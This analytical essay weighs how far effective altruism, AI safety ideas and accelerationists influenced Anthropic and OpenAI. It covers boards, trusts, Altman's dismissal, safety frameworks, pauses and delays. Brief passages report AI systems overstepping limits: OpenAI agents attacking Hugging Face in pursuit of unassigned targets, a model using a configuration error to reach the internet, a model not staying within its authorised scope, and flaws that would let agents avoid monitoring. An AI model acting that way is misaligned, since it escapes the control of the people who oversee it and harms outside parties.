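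At least four of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had links to effective altruism or its largest funder, Open Philanthropy. Zachary Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US and now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky and Amodei. Jason Matheny ran RAND, one of Open Philanthropy's larger grantees. Neil Buddy Shah, who chaired the Trust, had been managing director of GiveWell. The fifth, Kanika Bahl, led Evidence Action, a charity working on health in poor countries.

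Anthropic's board freely chose the trustees after a year-long search, and the founders had written an early version of the Trust into their first big investment agreement in 2021. Few start-ups let people who own no part of the business eventually choose most of the board, so it is reasonable to think that Anthropic's founders would have set up an ordinary company if they hadn't been worried about AI. This makes the Trust one of the better examples of ideas shaping a lab, though the ideas are those of AI safety rather than of effective altruism as a whole.

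It is unclear how much the Trust can do. A large enough majority of the stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent, although the majority required rises as the Trust gains power. The Trust has drawn criticism even from within effective altruism, the movement that supposedly controls the company. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Anthropic had not published the terms or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

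Anthropic's trustees have also become a more conventional group. Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined later, followed by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. Trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company.

*The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI*, an essay from late 2023, says that effective altruists had "full control of Anthropic". At the time, the Trust was due to elect only one of Anthropic's five directors. The claim could be true only if the Amodeis count as effective altruists whatever they call themselves. People who make it are objecting to what Dario Amodei believes. If he takes catastrophic risk seriously and acts on it, he doesn't need an outside donor to influence him, and cutting every tie between Anthropic and the movement would change very little.

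### The vote to remove Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. The board announced that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" and that this made its job harder, KION reported. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned as OpenAI's president in response. By 21 November the company had agreed to take both men back.

Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal. The other two were Altman and Brockman.

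| Director | Position in November 2023 | Link to effective altruism named at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI | None |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent director | None |
| Helen Toner | Independent director; worked at CSET, the Georgetown think tank | Open Philanthropy funded CSET |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent director; technology entrepreneur | Sat on the board of Effective Ventures, an effective altruism organisation |

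Removing Altman required a majority of the six directors. Toner and McCauley, who had links to the movement, could not have done it by themselves, but Sutskever and D'Angelo also needed their votes. The question is why all four voted as they did.

The announcement gave no examples, so Altman's supporters, reporters and people on Twitter supplied their own explanations. The most popular was a struggle between effective altruists on the board and accelerationists among the staff. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* repeated this story but expressed doubt about it, suggesting that the truth was probably "far less dramatic, and much more human".

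OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board had led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved too quickly for a full inquiry and had given him no chance to reply.

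OpenAI commissioned this review after Altman's return and released only a summary, so the finding that safety wasn't the cause deserves some suspicion. A company selling AI would much rather have lost its chief executive over his conduct than over the dangers of its technology. But the summary also supports the old board by stating that the board's announcement accurately described its reasons. A finding that ideologues had tried to stop progress would have suited Altman better.

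Helen Toner gave her own account two months later, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She accused Altman of withholding information from the board and "in some cases outright lying", in the wording that Fortune (2024) reports. Her examples were specific:

- The board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.
- Altman didn't tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as having no financial interest in the company.
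- He gave them inaccurate information, on several occasions, about the company's few formal safety processes.
- After Toner co-wrote a paper that he disliked, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

Toner said that Altman could always explain away a single incident, but that after years of such incidents the four directors no longer believed him. In October 2023, two executives also came to the board with screenshots and described "psychological abuse".

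Only one of her examples concerns safety, and in that one she objects to false information. This is compatible with WilmerHale's summary, according to which the directors were not reacting to an unsafe product. But it makes the summary look a little too simple, because directors who can't find out whether safety checks work have a safety problem as well as a trust problem.

### Testimony under oath

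More evidence came from Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. Musk owns a competitor and wanted the court to remove both men, so his lawyers had a strong motive to make Altman look bad. But they questioned firsthand witnesses, whom OpenAI's lawyers could also question.

Ilya Sutskever's evidence is the most important, because he started the process. He testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In a deposition in October 2025, he described a 52-page memo he wrote at the request of the independent directors. It opened by charging that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. When Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate,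 Sutskever answered, "Termination." He sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions with the directors "disappear".

The deposition also shows that some of the evidence was weak. Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had repeated a story about Altman's departure from Y Combinator that Murati had heard from a colleague, and that he never checked it with the colleague. He accused Altman of lying about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review, but did not know whether the model had gone through one. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that he thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

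Murati's first-hand testimony supports part of the memo. She said she had been concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

At the trial in Oakland in May 2026, Toner told the jury that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and a culture in which other people copied his behaviour (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman rejected all this, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

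Every witness had something at stake. Altman was defending his job, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats over the decision they were defending. Sutskever had left to found a competing company, but his remaining share of OpenAI, worth about $7 billion, gave him a strong financial reason not to damage it.

On 18 May, after about two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict therefore didn't settle who was telling the truth, and the case now goes to appeal with its central claims untested, according to Bloomberg Law. The trial did add sworn testimony about Altman from several people who largely agree with one another, and his sworn denial.

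### Coup or loss of trust

The word "coup" dates from the weekend of the dismissal. McCauley testified that the board heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Calling it a coup by effective altruists requires evidence that the movement's beliefs or interests drove the vote.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, linked Toner to Anthropic when she questioned Sutskever. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, which was associated with Holden Karnofsky, who had married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Each step is accurate, but the chain is very weak evidence. The same method would connect Altman to Anthropic, since he had worked with its founders for years and had welcomed Karnofsky onto his board.

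Toner's paper is better evidence. It appeared in October 2023, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and many boards would agree. At one point he supported removing her. That counts against the idea that the four directors belonged to a faction, because Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, was supposedly one of its members.

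The strongest evidence for the coup theory is that, after the dismissal, the remaining directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, as Reuters reports from Sutskever's testimony. The talks quickly collapsed, but a merger would have put the people in the industry with the closest ties to effective altruism in charge of both companies. Sutskever said that the other directors supported the idea more than he did and that Toner had suggested it. She replied publicly that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that he was wrong about the others' support, according to Marketing AI Institute.

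Nothing in the testimony shows that anyone had planned the merger before the vote. The board had just lost its chief executive, and OpenAI's staff were threatening to follow him to Microsoft, so it had a practical reason to call the one competitor run by former OpenAI leaders. The merger talks are consistent with either a plot or a panicked response to the crisis.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Few directors of an ordinary company would say so, and employees who heard it understandably thought they were dealing with fanatics.

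OpenAI's board, though, belonged to a nonprofit with a legal duty to its mission. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that such a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve OpenAI's mission, but he was sure those circumstances didn't exist in November 2023. Toner's remark is evidence of how far she was prepared to go once the crisis had started, but much weaker evidence of why she had voted to dismiss Altman.

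Several facts fit a dispute over candour better than a coup. Sutskever began the process, and had rarely talked to Toner or McCauley that year before they discussed Altman's management. The complaints came from executives who worked with Altman every day. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman but stayed on the board after his return, which would be surprising if D'Angelo had been part of a conspiracy. If the directors had wanted to slow AI down, they had the authority to delay a model or cut a budget. WilmerHale found no sign that the pace of development was behind their decision.

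The two explanations partly overlap, because directors who think a product could be catastrophic will put up with less dishonesty from the person building it. The board of a company with a less dangerous product might have given Altman a warning and a coach. McCauley testified that she doubted the board's oversight at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

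Concern for AI safety probably made the directors stricter, but Sutskever shared that concern and had no known link to effective altruism. Two directors with no ties to the movement might well have voted the same way after reading the memo, though they would probably have investigated first and warned Microsoft. The movement's clearest effect may have been to supply directors who had too little ordinary boardroom experience.

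### Who had the power in the end

Altman's dismissal lasted four days. It is the only known case in which people linked to effective altruism helped to make a major decision at OpenAI against its management. Most of the staff supported Altman. Toner thinks many did so because they had been told that the company would otherwise be destroyed, and some were about to make a lot of money by selling shares. She also thinks others were afraid of Altman. Microsoft had offered to hire him and would have hired employees who left with him.

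Altman later said on a podcast, quoted by California Insider, that the board "had the legal ability to fire me", but "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this "its own kind of governance failure".

Toner and McCauley then left the board, and the directors behind the alleged coup ended up with less influence than before. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". The three directors OpenAI added in March 2024 had led the Gates Foundation, Sony's entertainment business and the delivery company Instacart.

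The OpenAI episode also makes Anthropic's Trust look less powerful. The trustees have the right to choose most of Anthropic's directors, but OpenAI's nonprofit board had at least as much authority and gave way as soon as employees and investors sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees also own shares, so its trustees would be in a similar position if they tried to overrule Amodei.

### Whether effective altruists sped AI up

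The Economist claims that effective altruists "probably accelerated AI's progress" because they helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic, and more labs meant more competition. It presents no evidence for this argument, which depends on three claims that need checking: effective altruists helped to start the labs, the labs would otherwise have been weaker or absent, and an extra lab makes the others go faster.

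Even the first part is doubtful for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's grant came more than a year after the founding, and OpenAI had other significant funding. In 2023 alone, Microsoft invested $10 billion, more than 300 times the grant. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum calls it a misunderstanding to think the grant might have created OpenAI.

Ideas about AI risk seem to have contributed more to OpenAI's founding than effective altruism did. Neither Musk nor Altman was an effective altruist, but Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* attracted Musk's interest shortly before he put up the money, and Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". If nobody had feared powerful AI in the wrong hands, OpenAI might not have started, or might have started some years later as an ordinary company.

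The Economist has a stronger case with Anthropic. People with close ties to the movement founded the company, and others with such ties funded its early growth. Without those funders, the seven founders would probably have stayed at OpenAI or gone to another lab. They would still have built powerful models there, so the extra speed in AI development can't come from their work alone and has to come from competition.

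There is some evidence that competition speeds up AI development. The host of The TED AI Show recalls that Google hurried out its chatbot, Bard, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That is an example of a rival prompting an earlier product release, which is easier to demonstrate than faster research. OpenAI can hardly have ignored a competitor that has grown as large as Anthropic, but Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies would have competed with OpenAI anyway. One more lab matters most when there are only two or three, so Anthropic probably had its largest effect on the pace in its first few years.

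In November 2023 OpenAI's board held talks with Anthropic that, if successful, would have merged two of the leading AI labs. By The Economist's reasoning, the merger might have slowed AI down more than anything else effective altruists have been accused of attempting.

The movement may also have sped up OpenAI by sending it recruits. Open Philanthropy's support made OpenAI seem a respectable place to work for ambitious young people worried about AI, and career advisers recommended it for years. Some of those recruits did safety research, while others, like Jacob Coxon, worked on making the models more capable. Talented engineers were scarce enough that the recruits could have mattered more than the $30 million. But nobody has counted how many the movement sent, or how many of their jobs would otherwise have gone to someone just as good.

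## Influence on the labs: safety policies, releases and pauses

A lab's decision to delay a training run or hold back a model is better evidence of influence than marriages and board seats, because it usually comes with a date and a stated reason, and sometimes with a visible loss to the lab. Such decisions are still hard to interpret. In 2026 the labs faced security incidents, new laws, a huge share sale and a public campaign for restraint within a few months of one another, and any of these could have led to the same decision.

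### How safety frameworks spread

The labs' safety frameworks tie safeguards to a model's measured abilities. Much of that idea came from a small evaluation group that Beth Barnes started in 2022 inside the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's nonprofit. The group later became independent as METR. It has close ties to effective altruism through Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Barnes, who founded an EA society in Exeter in 2015, according to The Stanford Review.

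In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of these frameworks, and thanked Barnes's group for its help. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever it couldn't provide the safeguards those models required. This is the best-documented case of people from the movement shaping how a lab works, because outsiders with ties to the movement developed the idea and Anthropic then adopted it. Amodei had worked on AI accidents since 2016 and might have written a policy of this kind anyway, though it would probably have been different.

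OpenAI published its own framework that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and that same month 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish one. Silva and Oduro point out that companies write these documents internally, without public consultation, yet settle on the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Governments had worried about weapons and hacking for decades, so loss of control is better evidence of where the frameworks came from. AI safety researchers had written about it for years, and few customers were asking about it in 2023.

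Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how one lab's practices spread to others through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. If he is right, safety practices can spread because labs compete for staff, even to rivals that don't believe in them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates may praise the practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits care about.

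In February 2026 competition had the opposite effect. Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original pledge had barely constrained Anthropic, because it concerned models that nobody could build yet. By 2026, keeping it might have meant losing customers to OpenAI. Accelerationists did not have to persuade Anthropic, though e/acc's founders could fairly say that they expect markets to undermine attempts at restraint in this way.

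The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Pete Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. The deadline probably did not prompt the new policy, because a complete rewrite takes much longer than a day and the Pentagon was disputing Anthropic's terms for military customers.

A large developer can no longer drop its framework altogether, because California's SB 53 requires it to publish one and follow it. The law doesn't guarantee that the framework will be good. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy, and a less careful company could write only the compliance document.

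### What OpenAI promised its Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. That amount was fixed, so the team's share would fall to 10% once OpenAI's total supply had doubled.

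The team apparently didn't receive even that. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power and had never come close to giving it 20%. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Soon afterwards, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Such agreements may be one reason the evidence about the team's computing power comes from unnamed people.

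To keep its promise, OpenAI had to give safety research chips that it could otherwise have used to train its next product. Concern about losing control of AI led the company to announce the team, but apparently wasn't strong enough to make it provide the chips. The board crisis may have contributed to the team's end, since Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman six months earlier. Neither explanation requires accelerationist influence. The promise is better evidence for the influence of AI safety than of effective altruism, to which Sutskever had no known link.

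### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By that evening it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to GitHub user akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*).

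Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes an open letter by AI lab employees as a request for tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. The letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, cites the labs' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody knows how much that would speed up progress. The attack on Hugging Face had become public a week before the letter and probably made people more willing to sign and to listen.

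Two nonprofits with ties to effective altruism, Guidelight and Encode, supported the letter, and critics later called it part of an orchestrated campaign. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because one chief executive signed the letter and another's company helped to write it, it is little evidence that outsiders forced the labs to act.

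The labs had a reason unrelated to future generations to support a government-imposed slowdown. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they cooperated. A lab that slows down alone falls behind, and one that continues while its rivals slow down pulls ahead. Each lab therefore has a reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. The obvious solution is for a government to restrain them all at once, which would also suit the leading labs commercially because they would still be in front.

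The letter did not commit any lab to anything. Its clearest effect was that Amodei used its title for the plan he published six weeks later.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents pursued targets nobody had given them. The attack alarmed Amodei, who worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

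He also says he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because the models themselves showed what could go wrong.

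Campaigners had wanted a pause for more than three years, and Amodei knew their arguments and disagreed with them. He changed his position after the technology changed and the incidents happened, so the arguments weren't enough on their own. They may still have affected how he interpreted the incidents. Someone who had never taken loss of control seriously could have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure, much as The Stanford Review did.

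Anthropic also had commercial reasons for such a proposal. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that the company had already submitted draft documents for its share sale. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that slowing down need not let China overtake them. Amodei also asked for measures against unauthorised distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Such measures would protect Anthropic's products as well as the public.

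These interests make his proposal less of a sacrifice for Anthropic than it first appears. They are a much weaker explanation for why a company would invite inspectors in just before selling shares, when an embarrassing finding could lower the price.

### Letting evaluators in

Embedded evaluators were the first step of Amodei's plan and the only one Anthropic could take alone. They are outsiders with "employee-like access" who check whether a company follows its own safety practices. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would embed evaluators too.

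On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its results. METR, which grew out of the same circles as effective altruism, was therefore working inside a leading lab at the lab's invitation. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. The announcement also mentions the White House accord, but Amodei had made his promise 17 days before anyone signed it.

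The accord better explains what OpenAI did. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

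The companies still control much of what evaluators can do. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and the two firms have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody who does significant other business with a lab should evaluate it. METR doesn't have that conflict, but its personal ties to Anthropic raise a separate question.

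An earlier project shows the limits of access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave researchers internal data and interviews, then redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing this evidence would have given other developers a guide to going faster. He also conceded that it was commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, and readers can't tell how much each mattered.

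### OpenAI's September pause and the shelved release

Around 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

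The pause looks like a response to a security problem, since an incident started it and OpenAI ended it after making repairs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company had also paused some training for two weeks in August, before Jacob Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay. OpenAI was therefore willing to pause before September's campaign for a slowdown, though the campaign may have made the second pause easier to announce.

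People from the AI safety community contributed to the security work. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though they hadn't verified this (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). A good security firm could have reported similar flaws, and OpenAI would have needed to fix them whoever found them.

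OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to pause. Since July it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI labs. A company in that position would want to prevent another incident even if none of its staff worried about extinction. OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost", which is probably true, though outsiders can't easily measure what it lost in 11 days.

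On 28 September, during the pause, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Economist says in a leader on effective altruism, carried by Hindustan Times, that many recent incidents resemble frightening scenarios that effective altruists had described on their blogs years before. They deserve credit for that, and their predictions may have influenced which tests the labs run. But nobody has produced evidence that effective altruists were behind OpenAI's decision, which could have been made for commercial reasons alone, since businesses can't trust a model that exceeds its instructions.

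### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's explanation that the company acted in advance, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from model improvement to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

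Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay slowed Anthropic relative to its plans, but it looks smaller beside METR's finding that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks in a year, the other 46 weeks at double speed would bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a full year at the old pace. Smaller research projects also continued during the delay, so Anthropic would lose less than six weeks of progress.

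Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own assessment. Cotra has the kind of ties to effective altruism that critics look for, but she publicly contradicted Anthropic shortly before its share sale.

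Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone decides when the pause ends. It accepts that some delay probably took place, because Anthropic had disclosed one of "more than a month" in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming out ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models ten days before the company's shares began trading.

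Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement. But the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy them, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay.

Security is the best alternative explanation, because a company whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable asset. But security doesn't explain the work on alignment, or a new rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any model that "advances the frontier" for research into making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of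 the one it wants for everyone. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma could be expected to choose a shorter wait for itself, since a voluntary wait doesn't slow its competitors.

Anthropic has made larger sacrifices before. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a several-month lead. In both cases Anthropic seems to have done more than its revised policy required. Its leaders' beliefs about AI risk probably influenced these decisions more than anything OpenAI did in 2026. Those beliefs overlap with effective altruism, but Amodei held them long before the share sale and doesn't depend on the movement for direction.

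### What accelerationists can claim

The same standard should apply to accelerationists. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, fit their dislike of central control, and in July 2026 leading AI companies signed a letter defending such models. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign. In a statement three days later, Anthropic warned about misuse by criminals and authoritarian governments but said it had never advocated a ban. The letter shows that the companies and the accelerationists agreed about open-weight models, but not that the accelerationists influenced the companies. Companies were sharing models before e/acc existed, and a company that is behind its competitors can attract developers by giving its models away.

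Investors are a more plausible source of pressure. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, so it knew shareholders might object. But investors can want faster growth without being influenced by Andreessen's manifesto. The closest thing to a documented case is still Altman's return in 2023, when Microsoft and employees with shares to sell supported him. They were defending a chief executive and a great deal of money rather than a philosophy.

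Greg Brockman is the most interesting test of whether donations reveal how a lab operates, because he helps to run OpenAI. Texas Public Radio lists him among the tech right, and he and his wife gave $25 million to the super PAC he helped to found. On 30 November 2026 he and Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, although his donations would suggest that he would resist limits on OpenAI. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

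NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that he loved technological acceleration "but I love people more". OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Brockman's donations are good evidence of what he wants from Congress but a poor guide to what OpenAI will do with a model. He may oppose particular laws without opposing restraint, or he may want limits that OpenAI helps to design. The company has already suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

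Nvidia's opposition to a slowdown seems to have had even less effect on the labs. Jensen Huang argued against one in September, but OpenAI paused that month and Anthropic delayed its next model. Huang may have had more success with the government, since Trump told him the warnings were a hoax. Labs that depend on Nvidia's chips might hesitate to offend it, but nobody has shown that the company used this dependence to change a training schedule.

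| Decision | Claimed influence | Best evidence for it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy | Effective altruists and AI safety researchers | The group that became METR helped to develop it | The founders' own long-standing concern about AI risk |
| Other labs' safety frameworks | AI safety researchers | The frameworks cover the same dangers, including loss of control | Competition for staff, promises to governments and, later, SB 53 |
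| Anthropic's February 2026 revision | Accelerationists | The result is one they would welcome | Competition with other labs |
| OpenAI's Superalignment promise and the team's end | AI safety researchers, then accelerationists | OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power but reportedly never delivered it | Demand for chips and the aftermath of the board crisis |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Effective altruists | Two nonprofits with ties to the movement supported it | The labs' own interest in slowing down together |
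| Amodei's essay and embedded evaluators | Effective altruists | METR works inside Anthropic | Faster AI research and the Hugging Face attack; for OpenAI, also the White House accord |
| OpenAI's September pause | Campaigners for a slowdown | Safety researchers had found weaknesses in its systems | A security incident and legal exposure |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | AI safety researchers | The model failed in a way they had long warned about | Customers need a model that follows instructions |
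| Anthropic's six-week delay | AI safety researchers | Anthropic cited no incident and moved staff to safety work | Protecting its weights from theft, and its reputation |
| Open-weight releases | Accelerationists | Companies publicly defended open models | Attracting developers |
| Continued rapid development | Accelerationist donors, investors and Nvidia | Political donations and public opposition to a slowdown | Revenue and fear of falling behind |
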